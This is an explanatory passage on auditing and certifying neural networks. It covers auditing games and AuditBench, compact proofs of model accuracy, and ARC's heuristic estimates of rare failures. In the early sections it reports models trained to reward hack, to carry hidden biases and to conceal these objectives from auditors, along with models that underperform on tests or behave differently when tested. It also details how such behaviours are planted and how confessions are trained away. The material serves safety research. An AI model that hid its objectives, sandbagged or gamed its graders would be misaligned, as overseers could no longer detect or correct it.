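Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic used such a model for an auditing game in 2025. They gave it the objective of reward hacking, which means earning high scores from the process that grades its answers without doing what its designers want. They then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams of people investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective.

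Teams can also make progress in such a game without looking inside the network. Two techniques from Marks and colleagues use only the model's text. One makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and the other makes it continue plain text outside any conversation. A model that has learned to hide information as an assistant may reveal it in another role. A team's success is therefore evidence for interpretability tools only if the team's findings depended on them. In a different game, however, black-box access (using a model without seeing its weights or activations) was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

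Three of the four teams succeeded, but four teams are too few to estimate precisely how often such teams would succeed. If each team had the same independent chance of success, the 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from about 19% to 99%. The researchers also can't repeat the game with people who already know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built AuditBench, a larger collection of 56 models made from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another is giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Each behaviour has four models, one for each combination of two ways of planting the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess.

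They used two methods to plant a behaviour in the model. One was to train it on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other was to train it on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. To prevent confessions, they collected prompts that had made the model confess and trained it to answer them without revealing anything. In a stricter version, they also penalised the original confessions during training.

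These choices made a large difference. An AI investigator, allowed ten guesses per attempt, named the behaviour in 51.3% of attempts on models trained on documents with the milder concealment training, but in only 22.2% on models trained on demonstrations with the stricter version. Compared with conversation alone, tools that read or steer activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group. They made almost no difference on demonstration-trained models with the milder concealment training, and lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stricter kind. An inspector who had practised only on the easiest group would overestimate how well the tools work and how reliable the certificates based on them are.

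### How planted cases differ from natural ones

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's representations, whereas a natural fault might be more spread out. Training documents can also leave clues. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models trained on synthetic documents to believe false facts. An auditor could expose these facts by asking the model about surprising beliefs. The paper advises researchers preparing auditing games to check for such tricks and make sure the documents don't describe the planted facts as surprising.

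But planting a behaviour can also make a model harder to interpret. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined a collection called Pando, whose models use a hidden rule to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. This is close to the trustee problem, because inspectors are scored on how well they predict decisions they have not seen. The original training had damaged the models' general abilities, and on a test of conversation they scored only 85.7% as well as the model they came from. The researchers retrained 80 of them with a gentler method that compares preferred answers with rejected ones. The logit lens tended to become more useful for finding the rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most. Among 19 models from another collection, the logit lens's success correlated at 0.76 with scores on a test of general knowledge.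 A tool that fails on a damaged model might therefore work on an undamaged one.

To limit the damage, Wang, Bau and Wallace blend the weights of the trained model with those of the original:

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_trained.

The behaviour is at full strength when q = 1 and disappears when q = 0. A tester can look for a value in between at which the model still shows the behaviour but otherwise acts normally.

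A test model may also lack the behaviour it is supposed to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them as tests. Each had to show its stated behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the lower end of a 95% confidence interval had to put its rate more than 20 percentage points above that of an unmodified model. Only seven passed. Screening makes it more likely that the remaining models have their stated behaviours, but it also excludes models that show them rarely. A trustee that broke its promise in one triggering game out of 100 would fail the screening, although an investor with a lot to lose would still want to know about it.

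Finally, the testers know that every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so an investigator never has to decide that a model is clean, and a wrong guess is not penalised if another of the ten guesses is right. An inspector who issues certificates has to decide when to stop looking. A test of that decision would have to mix models that have planted behaviours with clean ones, unlabelled, and count false alarms as well as misses.

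### How many cases support a 1% miss rate

Suppose an inspector claims to miss fewer than 1% of trustees with a hidden tendency to break promises. To support the claim with 95% confidence, the inspector must catch 299 planted cases without a miss (the rule of three gives about 300). A test that allows one miss needs 473 cases, and one that allows two needs 628. The inspector has to choose the number of cases in advance, because an inspector who can keep adding cases until the result looks good will pass too often.

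Even a good inspector could easily fail to catch 299 cases in a row. The chance of catching them all is only 22% for an inspector with a true miss rate of 0.5%, and 74% for one with a rate of 0.1%.

The cases also have to be independent. An inspector who found the planted behaviour in each of the 56 AuditBench models could claim a miss rate below about 5.2% if each model were a separate test. But if finding a behaviour in one model meant finding it in the other three that share it, there would be only 14 separate tests, and the limit would be about 19%. Either limit would apply only to tendencies like the ones the testers planted, in models trained in similar ways.

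As with a deception probe, how far an investor can trust a passing result depends on both the miss rate and how common hidden tendencies are. Suppose one trustee in ten has a hidden tendency, and the inspector never raises a false alarm. With a 1% miss rate, a trustee that passes inspection has about a 1 in 900 chance of hiding one. That might satisfy an investor who needs p to be 0.99, if the trustee otherwise keeps its promises, but not one who needs 0.9999. With the 77.8% miss rate from AuditBench's hardest group, the chance is about 8%, only slightly lower than the 10% before inspection.

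## Turning an explanation into a proof

A proof about the network's own weights would not depend on a sample of faults, as a test on planted cases does. The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible input, but there are usually far too many. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, shortened the work by using an explanation of how the network reaches its answers. This gives a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy, which is closer to the actual accuracy when the explanation is better.

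### A checker that need not trust the explanation

A compact proof consists of a program, here called the checker, and a mathematical argument about it. The checker takes a network's weights and calculates a number b. The argument shows that for any weights at all, b is no higher than the network's true average score:

average of f(correct answer, network's answer) ≥ b,

where the average is over a stated distribution of inputs and f is a scoring rule. If f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, b is a lower bound on accuracy. If f is 1 for a kept promise and 0 for a broken one, an investor whose games come from that distribution can use b as p.

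The explanation identifies which parts of the computation matter. The checker in effect gives the remaining parts whatever values would do the most damage, a method Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation.

Suppose an investor can give the toy trustee any whole amount from 1 to 200, and the explanation is that unit A computes the repayment. Unit B can reach 300, which would subtract 1,500 from a repayment of at most 300. If the checker assumes this for every investment, it can't guarantee any repayment, so the bound is 0%. A better explanation adds that B stays at zero for investments up to 100. The checker can confirm this from B's weights and treat investments above and below that limit separately, which raises the bound to 50%, the true rate. The explanation based on A alone gives no guarantee, even though A's circuit had a perfect faithfulness score on small investments.

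The explanation can come from anyone, including a committer who wants to mislead. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) requires the lower bound on accuracy to hold whatever explanation the checker receives. A false explanation can make the bound lower than necessary but cannot push it above the true accuracy, so the investor only has to trust the checker and the argument behind it.

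### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues chose a task small enough to check exhaustively. The network receives four numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. It is a transformer with 8,320 weights, one layer, one attention head and no blocks of neurons. The researchers trained 151 such networks from different random starting weights, and the networks' average accuracy was 99.92%.

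They studied one of these networks closely and then confirmed that the others worked the same way. The attention head attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. If the input is 40, 62, 3 and 0, almost all the attention goes to 62. If it is 62, 61, 61 and 61, the largest number gets only about 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53%, so inputs are harder when other numbers are close to the largest.

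The researchers wrote 102 versions of the proof, which use this explanation to different degrees:

- The brute-force proof uses none of it and runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs.
- The cubic proof relies on the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average of what it copies. To certify the input 62, 12, 3, 40, the checker looks at simpler inputs such as 62, 12, 12, 40 and 62, 3, 3, 40. If the network gets all the relevant simpler inputs right, even in the least favourable order, it must also get the mixture right. The number of cases grows with the cube of the number of tokens.
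- The sub-cubic proofs also use the fact that the head attends little to small numbers. For numbers well below the largest, the checker doesn't examine each one but assumes the most harmful.

In *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on the project, Gross gives the number of cases for each kind of proof. The last column of the table shows how many of the 16,777,216 inputs the average bound leaves uncertified.

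| Proof | Cases | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Inputs not certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 16,777,216 | 0.9992 | about 2⁴⁷ | 13,000 |
| Cubic | 1,048,576 | 0.9531 | about 2²⁵ | 787,000 |
| Sub-cubic | about 65,536 | 0.702 | about 2²¹ | 5.0 million |

The cubic proof takes about a four-millionth of the computation of the brute-force proof and loses less than five percentage points. Cutting the computation by a further factor of about 16 loses another 25 points.

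Taking the worst case of each part of a network separately can make a bound much weaker than it needs to be. Suppose one part adds between 0 and 10 to the right answer's score, depending on the largest number, and another part always subtracts whatever the first part adds, so their combined effect is zero. A checker that treats the parts separately gets a worst case of 0 from the first and −10 from the second, a combination that no input can produce. To reduce this problem, Gross and colleagues moved the average effect of one part into the calculation for the other, so that the checker took the worst case only of what remained. Without this step, the sub-cubic bound was 0.349 instead of 0.702.

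Compact proofs are most useful when brute force is infeasible. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, the brute-force proof would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which the researchers estimate is 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average.

### The inputs that the bound leaves out

A bound of 0.9531 would just satisfy the investor who needs p ≥ 0.95, provided that every input is equally likely. But it leaves about 787,000 inputs uncertified. The average network gets only about 13,000 inputs wrong, so it answers most of the 787,000 correctly, but the proof couldn't establish this. We can't tell from the bound which of them it gets wrong. If one of those inputs stands for the only game in which the investor entrusts all their savings, the network could fail on it and the bound would still be true.

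If the average is all that matters, ordinary testing does better. A tester who ran one of these networks on 10,000 random inputs and saw eight errors could put its accuracy above 99.8% with 95% confidence. The proof does remove the risk of a lucky sample. The checker reaches its total by counting groups of inputs for which it has proved every answer right. If it also listed those groups, the investor would have a worst-case guarantee for the inputs in them, which testing can't provide. That would help only an investor who can decline games outside those groups.

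### How small errors add up

The network computes how much attention each number gets by multiplying four matrices, which are tables of numbers derived from its weights. The product is very close to a simple pattern in which a number's score depends on its size. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, this pattern has a strength (singular value) of about 7,440, and the next strongest is below 15. Multiplying out the matrices takes a lot of computation, so the researchers tried to remove the main patterns from each matrix separately and bound the effect of what was left, which looked like noise.

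They knew the right answer because they had also done the full multiplication. The leftover parts change the difference between two numbers' scores by at most 1.85. A step up in size raises a number's score by about 7 on the same scale, so the true error is worth about a quarter of a step. The cheaper methods gave much larger limits:

| How the checker limits the error | Limit | Equivalent steps in size |
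|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Best shortcut found | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Limit each matrix by its largest singular value, then multiply the limits | 43 | 6 |
| The same, using the sum of squares of each matrix's entries | 2,732 | 390 |

The largest and smallest numbers are only 63 steps apart, but with the last method the checker cannot rule out an error equivalent to 390 steps, so the bound on accuracy is useless. The limits grow because the checker has to allow for the worst input to one matrix producing the worst input to the next, through all four matrices. These worst cases rarely occur together in noise-like matrices, but the checker can't assume that without a proof.

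The problem gets worse as networks grow. Suppose the right answer leads by 3, and 100 unexplained parts can each change that lead by up to 0.1. In the worst case, they reduce the lead by 10, so the checker cannot certify the answer. But if each part is equally likely to add or subtract 0.1, independently of the others, the typical total change is about √100 × 0.1 = 1. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why a network's errors don't build up. They suggest replacing the worst case with an estimate of the typical case, which gives up the guarantee.

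### Proofs for other networks

Wu and colleagues applied the method to networks that receive two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and must work out the effect of doing one after the other. Earlier researchers had proposed two explanations of such networks. One, the coset explanation, groups rearrangements into families that a neuron treats alike. Wu and colleagues found structure that neither explanation covered, and turned their own explanation and the coset explanation into checkers.

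Their checker builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates a limit on how far the real network can differ from it. If the right answer leads by 5 in the idealised network and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must be right. If they could reduce it by 6, the checker certifies nothing for that input. The idealised network has a symmetry that makes its lead the same for every pair of rearrangements, so the checker can find that lead with a single run.

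They trained 100 networks, whose true accuracy averaged 100%. The new checker guaranteed an accuracy close to 100% for about half of them and 0% for the rest, in about a third of the time that brute force took. The checker for the coset explanation guaranteed 0% for every network. Many of the networks on which the new checker failed turned out not to fit the researchers' explanation. So a committer whose trustee got a bound of 0% might only need to retrain it from a new random start. For an investor, a bound of 0% isn't evidence that a network will fail.

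This study also compared proofs with interventions, the usual test of a circuit. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions from earlier tests of the coset explanation on a network where that explanation could not be right. The results still seemed to support it. A high bound is therefore stronger support for an explanation than a successful intervention. A low bound is weaker evidence against the explanation, because it may be partly right and the checker may compute a lower bound than necessary.

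Neither the networks of Gross and colleagues nor their proofs included blocks of neurons, which most transformers have. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, took on such a block in networks that add numbers on a clock face with the Pizza algorithm. The block has to double an angle, and researchers had previously confirmed that it does so only by trying every input. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons work like the thin rectangles that students use to estimate the area under a curve. For a dial that turns at speed k, the curve belongs to the identity

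∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs over a full circle, a and b are the numbers to add, and c is a possible answer. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each neuron contributes one rectangle, and the checker can limit the gap between the rectangles and the true area without running every input. The time it needs grows only in proportion to the number of weights. The researchers aimed for a limit below 100% of the block's typical output, which is enough to show that the explanation has some validity but much weaker than a guarantee of correct answers.

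The study also found that these networks handle numbers on opposite sides of the clock face with extra dials that turn twice as fast as the main ones.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), a newer paper on the same task, proves that idealised networks built from square and cosine waves almost surely reach perfect accuracy as the number of neurons grows without limit. To certify a particular trained network this way, someone would still have to prove a bound on how far its weights depart from the ideal, because those departures introduce unexplained errors.

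### Whether guarantees are a reasonable goal

All these networks are tiny compared with a modern language model, and some researchers doubt that the approach will ever work on one. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that large networks are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracing molecules. They point out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and argue that if a paragraph could capture what those weights do, a far smaller model would probably have sufficed. In their view, an explanation short enough for a person to grasp has to leave out unusual cases, which are often where the risks lie. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons.

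The argument about length is less damaging to compact proofs than to explanations a person has to remember. The checker uses all the weights, and its calculation can run to millions of steps. It only has to take fewer steps than trying every input, and the number of possible inputs can grow much faster than the number of weights. Lengthening the input from four numbers to 20 adds 512 weights to the networks of Gross and colleagues but raises the number of possible inputs from 2²⁴ to 2¹²⁰.

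The argument about unusual cases is harder to answer. A compact proof accounts for them, because the checker counts every case it can't cover as a failure. But an investor who faces one of those cases still has no guarantee, whether the explanation left it out or the checker couldn't cover it.

The online post *Reasons for my pessimism about mechanistic interpretability* raises a similar doubt, based on the logical difference between showing that something exists and showing that something holds in every case. Researchers can point to a statement about horses and show that a "horse" feature is active, but safety may require a way to tell, for any statement, whether it is about horses. One commenter, who had set out his views in Google DeepMind's published approach to AI safety, agreed but thought guarantees were "obviously doomed by all methods", not just interpretability, because networks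 are too complex. He thought safety plans should not depend on guarantees.

Another commenter replied that medicine doesn't rely on claims about all cases. Proving that a new drug won't kill people 20 years later would take a 20-year study, but regulators approve drugs sooner, and this has mostly worked. The comparison suits an investor who needs p to be 0.95 and can rely on past results. It is less reassuring when the stakes are very high, or when the network might behave differently because it is being tested, which a drug can't do.

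Defenders of compact proofs mostly make a more modest claim. Gross and colleagues say that whether the method can scale is an open question, and that a proof which is hard to shorten shows that someone's understanding of the network is incomplete. In his talk, Gross points out that "I ran the model on every input" is a perfectly faithful but useless explanation. Measuring proof length penalises such an explanation, which faithfulness scores can't do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compare several interpretability methods against standards from the philosophy of science and find compact proofs promising, partly because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. Jaburi also worked on the proofs about rearrangements. The paper also describes finding useful bounds for much larger models as an open problem.

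The measure has already been useful to researchers. Wu and colleagues discovered that they didn't fully understand some of their networks only when they tried and failed to get a bound. But a cleverer mathematician might get a better bound from the same explanation, so the bound doesn't measure the explanation alone. The sub-cubic bound, for example, doubled after a change in how the checker added up two effects. The investor needs a bound that certifies behaviour, not just one that measures understanding. A bound of 0% may help a researcher decide where to look next, but it gives the investor no value for p.

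### Stating the promise

Even a perfect checker needs a scoring rule f. For the largest of four numbers the rule is obvious, and "return half of what you receive" is almost as easy. Suppose instead that the trustee's designer promises a fair share. The investor starts with 10, the trustee starts with nothing, and the sum entrusted triples as before. There are several reasonable readings of the promise:

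| Meaning of "a fair share" | Repayment if the investor entrusts 10 | Repayment if the investor entrusts 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The original investment | 10 | 4 |
| Half of the tripled sum | 15 | 6 |
| The investment plus half of the gain | 20 | 8 |
| Whatever leaves both with the same amount | 15 | 3 |

A network that always returns half of what it receives satisfies the promise in every game under the second reading and in none under the third, so the proven bound for the same weights could be 100% or 0%, depending only on which reading someone wrote down as f. Two of the readings agree when the investor entrusts 10 but not when the investor entrusts 4, so the parties might not notice that they had different rules in mind until an unusual game came up. A committer who chooses the wording can pick the reading that the network already satisfies.

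Fairness may also depend on facts missing from the network's inputs, such as how much the investor can afford to lose or what the two sides said to each other beforehand, and a rule based on those inputs cannot account for them. Someone also has to choose the stated distribution, which sets how likely each kind of game is. Gross and colleagues gave every input the same probability. Their method extends to other distributions, but a proof cannot show that the chosen distribution matches the games an investor will play.

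The parties can avoid some of this by promising an exact amount. Agents that cooperate by proving facts about each other's programs need a similarly exact statement. If a promise can't be written as a formula, such as a promise to negotiate in good faith, the parties could train a second network to judge whether the first had complied and use its verdict as f. The checker would then have to cover both networks and make pessimistic assumptions about more unexplained parts. The proof would establish how often the second network approves of the trustee's choices, but the parties would still need to test whether it judges good faith correctly.

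## Estimating rare behaviour from the weights without a proof

When a compact proof gives only a useless bound, an inspector can give up the guarantee and instead estimate the typical effect of the network's unexplained parts, as Gross and colleagues suggested. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small research organisation that works on AI alignment theory, has been developing such estimates since 2022. They matter most to an investor who has a lot at stake and worries about a breach so rare that testing would probably never produce one.

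### Presuming independence

Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out the approach in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). People who can't calculate a quantity exactly often estimate it by treating two things as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. For two quantities X and Y, the default is

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y],

where E means the average. A heuristic argument is a chain of such estimates. It works by deduction from the structure of the thing in question, as a proof does, but a later argument can overturn its conclusion.

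Suppose a trustee breaks its promise exactly when "A and B" and "B and C" are both true, where A, B and C are independent facts about the game, each true half the time. Each pair is true a quarter of the time, so treating the pairs as independent gives a default estimate of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 for the breach rate. If someone then explains that B appears in both pairs, we can raise the estimate to 1/8, the probability that all three facts are true, without running the network.

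ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows how much this way of reasoning could save. Imagine a program that examines a network's outputs and reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once. Each condition holds on one input in a million, and the structure of the network gives reason to treat them as independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Estimating this by sampling would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs. Estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million.

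The estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occur together, the true rate is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. If two of them always coincide and the third is independent, it is 10⁻¹². A proof that used only the three separate rates could not guarantee anything below 10⁻⁶, because it must allow for the conditions coinciding. For a trustee that plays 10,000 games, a rate of 10⁻⁶ means about a 1% chance of at least one breach, and a rate of 10⁻¹⁸ means practically none. The heuristic estimate is therefore far more useful than the proof if the presumption of independence holds, but far too optimistic if everyone has missed a correlation.

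### Counting the surprise in an explanation

An inspector who relies on such an estimate needs some way to tell whether the explanation behind it has left out anything important. ARC's answer is surprise accounting, which scores an explanation in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a coin that lands heads carries 1 bit and a 1-in-2,048 coincidence carries 11. The score has two parts:

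total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

ARC measures an explanation's total surprise in bits. Some of it comes from checks the explanation relies on whose results nobody could have predicted. The rest is how unexpected the network's actual performance still is to someone who has the explanation. Training selects one set of weights out of a great many, and ARC measures this selection in bits too. ARC considers the network fully understood if the explanation's total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of selection. If it is greater, part of the network's success still looks like luck.

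ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, includes one small enough to do the whole calculation by hand. The network reads two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, and has to say which is the second largest, which with two numbers means the smaller. It has two neurons and 10 weights. Writing h for the pair of activations, it computes

h₁ = ReLU(W_in x₀)

h₂ = ReLU(W_rec h₁ + W_in x₁)

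scores = W_out h₂

and chooses the position with the higher score.

ARC wrote a version by hand that is always right. Its input weights W_in are 1 and −1, the rows of W_rec are (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and the rows of W_out are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If the inputs are 3 and then 5, the activations after the first number are (3, 0). The second step gives (−3 + 5, 3 − 5) = (2, −2), which ReLU turns into (2, 0). The scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly outputs the first position, where the 3 was.

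The trained network only approximates this. Its ReLUs divide the plane of input pairs into six wedges that meet at the origin, and in each wedge the difference between the two scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with both coefficients positive. In the four wedges that lie entirely on one side of the line x₀ = x₁, it is enough to know which coefficient is larger. The line passes through the other two wedges, so the network is accurate there only if the coefficients are almost equal. They agree to within about 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹).

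| Step in the explanation | Surprise (bits) |
|---|---|
| Rescale the neurons so that the input weights are 1 or −1, which never changes the output | 0 |
| Check the signs of all 10 weights, and whether each of the four in W_rec is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Deduce the six wedges from those checks | 0 |
| Check which coefficient is larger in each of four wedges | 4 |
| Check that the coefficients agree to 1 part in 2,048 in each of two wedges | 22 |
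| Total | about 40 |

The error rate follows from the last check. ARC draws both inputs from a standard bell curve, so every direction in the plane is equally likely. A mismatch of 1 part in 2,048 tilts the network's dividing line away from the true one by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each of the two wedges. The two tilts add up to 1/2,048 of a radian out of 2π, so the network errs on about 1 input in 13,000 (2π × 2,048). This is very close to the error rate ARC measured by running the network, which a tester would have needed tens of thousands of runs to find. An investor who can tolerate a breach in 1 game out of 10,000 could accept a trustee with this failure rate.

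Since the calculation is almost exact, hardly any surprise remains beyond the 40 bits. ARC thinks training plausibly used about 40 bits of selection, because it probably had to make the coefficients match in the two difficult wedges. ARC has not measured this. The only firm upper limit on this selection is the size of the weights, which would be 320 bits if each weight took up 32 bits.

### Where understanding stops

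The largest AlgZoo network that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 weights and finds the second largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. The number of regions to check grows exponentially with the number of steps, so checking them one at a time would soon require more bits of surprise than the weights contain. ARC instead used approximate symmetries to cover several regions with one check. The resulting estimates of the network's accuracy were about as efficient as sampling, although ARC is less sure that this amounts to full understanding. ARC also used what it had learned to write an improved network by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

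The next network on which ARC spent serious effort has 432 weights and 16 neurons. It finds the second largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of the neurons do. Two of them together track the largest number so far. One holds the largest number before the latest input, and the other holds the amount by which the latest input exceeds it. After the inputs 3 and 7, they hold 3 and 4. If the next input is 5, they change to 7 and 0. A third neuron holds the amount by which the largest number so far exceeds the latest input. The other two each leave out one particular earlier input, find the largest of the remaining numbers and subtract the latest input from it. Leaving out an input helps because, if it was the largest, the largest of the remaining numbers is the second largest overall.

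This would be a success by the usual standards of circuit research. The five neurons have clear labels, and a 22-neuron network that ARC wrote by hand, extending the same idea, reached 99% accuracy. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections that fit no such description, and the errors from treating approximate patterns as exact grow with each neuron added. ARC could not turn its labels into an estimate of how often the network fails. It has published the problem as a challenge and says that an estimate as efficient as sampling would be a major research breakthrough. Because a language model can easily do the same task, ARC regards fully understanding these networks as practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model.

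### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal than full understanding. It wants estimates made from the weights to be at least as accurate as estimates from sampling that use the same amount of computation. ARC conjectures that this is always possible and calls the conjecture the matching sampling principle.

Let M be a network design and θ its weights. The network receives a context c, such as the terms of a deal, and other details x that vary at random. An estimator G receives the weights, an explanation π of their structure, the context, and a tolerance ε. It has to estimate the network's average output over x. According to the principle, every design has an estimator, and every set of weights has an explanation no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights themselves, such that two conditions hold for every ε:

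time taken by G ≤ constant × (1/ε²) × time for one run of the network

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))]

The time condition allows G about as long as it takes to run the network 1/ε² times. The error condition requires its squared error to be no larger than the expected squared error from averaging those runs. Without the context, the explanation could state the correct average and G could copy it. When there are a great many possible contexts, a short explanation can't include the answer for each one.

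The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a condition that has no formal definition. As a rule of thumb, it may never assume that inputs it hasn't tried behave like those it has. Suppose the default estimate of a network's output is 0, there are 2²⁰ possible inputs (about a million), and the estimator runs 100 of them and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further explanation gives 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because it keeps the default of 0 for every input it hasn't run. If the network really does always output 1, ARC believes that a short explanation of why exists, and the estimator should change its answer only when it receives that explanation. This rule would protect an investor against a trustee that behaves well only when tested.

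ARC uses an example to show why deduction should keep up with sampling. A circuit has 100 yes-or-no inputs, and its average output should be 0.5 by default but is really 0.49. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. The gap is too large to be an accident, so something in the circuit must cause it. Perhaps several parts share an input, as in the example with B, and the explanation can include that. Or perhaps only 10 of the 100 inputs matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 for just 49% of their 1,024 combinations. There is no deeper reason for the 49%, but an estimator that knows which inputs matter can run all 1,024 combinations. If it has time for only half of them, it can presume that the rest split evenly, which is still slightly better than sampling.

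Matching sampling isn't enough when breaches are rare. With ε = 0.01, the estimator is allowed as much time as 10,000 runs. If the trustee breaks its promise half the time, the variance is 0.25 and the typical error is at most about 0.005. If it breaks its promise once in a million games, the variance is about 10⁻⁶ and the typical error can be as large as about 10⁻⁵, ten times the rate of breaches. Trained networks have a lot of structure, so ARC hopes that an estimator which matches sampling on every network, including those with no structure to exploit, will do much better than sampling on trained ones, but this doesn't follow from the principle itself.

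Unlike most interpretability researchers, ARC also does not aim for explanations that people can understand. It expects trained networks to contain mathematical structures too complicated for anyone to follow. The explanation would be written in a formal language, might be as large and unreadable as the network, and would serve only as input to the estimator. This answers part of Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection that an explanation short enough for a person to understand must omit the unusual cases. However, the investor would receive a number and have to trust the process that produced it.

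### Estimates for wide random networks

ARC's main success so far is with untrained networks. Its method, cumulant propagation, carries a statistical summary of the activations from layer to layer without running the network on any input. The summary consists of cumulants, which are the mean and variance of each activation, the covariance between pairs, and higher-order terms for features such as lopsidedness and relationships among three or more activations.

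A small example shows why the higher-order terms matter. Two neurons each apply ReLU to an independent input from a standard bell curve, and a third applies ReLU to the sum of their outputs. Each of the first two outputs has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, so their sum has a mean of 0.798 and a variance of 0.682. An estimator that uses only this mean and variance, and assumes a bell curve, gives some probability to negative sums. The third neuron would raise those to zero, so the estimator puts its mean output at 0.871. But the sum is never negative, so the last ReLU changes nothing and the true mean is still 0.798. The estimate is 9% too high because the mean and variance don't capture the distribution's lopsided shape. In a wide network with random weights, each neuron adds up many roughly independent contributions, which makes the bell curve a much better starting point.

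ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) applies the method to multilayer perceptrons, networks built only from layers of units like those in the toy trustee. The task was to estimate the average output when both the weights and the inputs are random. For a fixed number of layers and a width of n neurons, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while ARC's best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε². On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions beat sampling at amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the operations.

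The result for rare events is more relevant to a certificate. Sampling N inputs gives almost no information about events much rarer than 1 in N. With a similar number of operations, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than 1 in N to within 30%. When it performs that well, it could estimate a failure rate of about one in a million with the computation needed for 10,000 runs. By the rule of three, showing through testing alone that the rate is below one in a million, with 95% confidence, would take about three million tests without a failure.

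Those gains are measured in arithmetic operations. The algorithms often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC hadn't tried to optimise them for real hardware. They also get worse as the number of layers grows. The most serious limit is that the networks were untrained, with random weights, so they had not learned any behaviour such as keeping or breaking promises. Training can make particular high-order relationships important, and the algorithm ignores most of those. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the explanation after each small change that training makes to the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder.

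Some of ARC's other results are small steps in that direction. In 2025 it reported a method for estimating the chance that a random input satisfies a long list of random linear conditions. This is a richer version of the three-condition example in which the conditions can overlap. The method adds one condition at a time and keeps a simplified formula for the inputs that have satisfied all the conditions so far. ARC also reported substantial progress, but not a complete solution, on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final weights are trained.

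### Rare outputs of small language models

ARC has also studied rare events in trained networks, using less ambitious methods. Its first empirical paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Language Model Outputs*, studies small transformers that always output the token they score highest. The task is to estimate how often a model will output a particular token on inputs from a specified distribution, when that output is too rare to show up in ordinary sampling.

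The paper compares importance sampling with activation extrapolation. Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the rare token more likely, samples them more often, and adjusts the estimate for the oversampling. Suppose triggering inputs are sampled at 10,000 times their original frequency, and 50 of 10,000 runs produce the token. The estimated rate is (50/10,000)/10,000, or one in two million. Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to its token scores, and calculates how often the rare token would score highest under that distribution.

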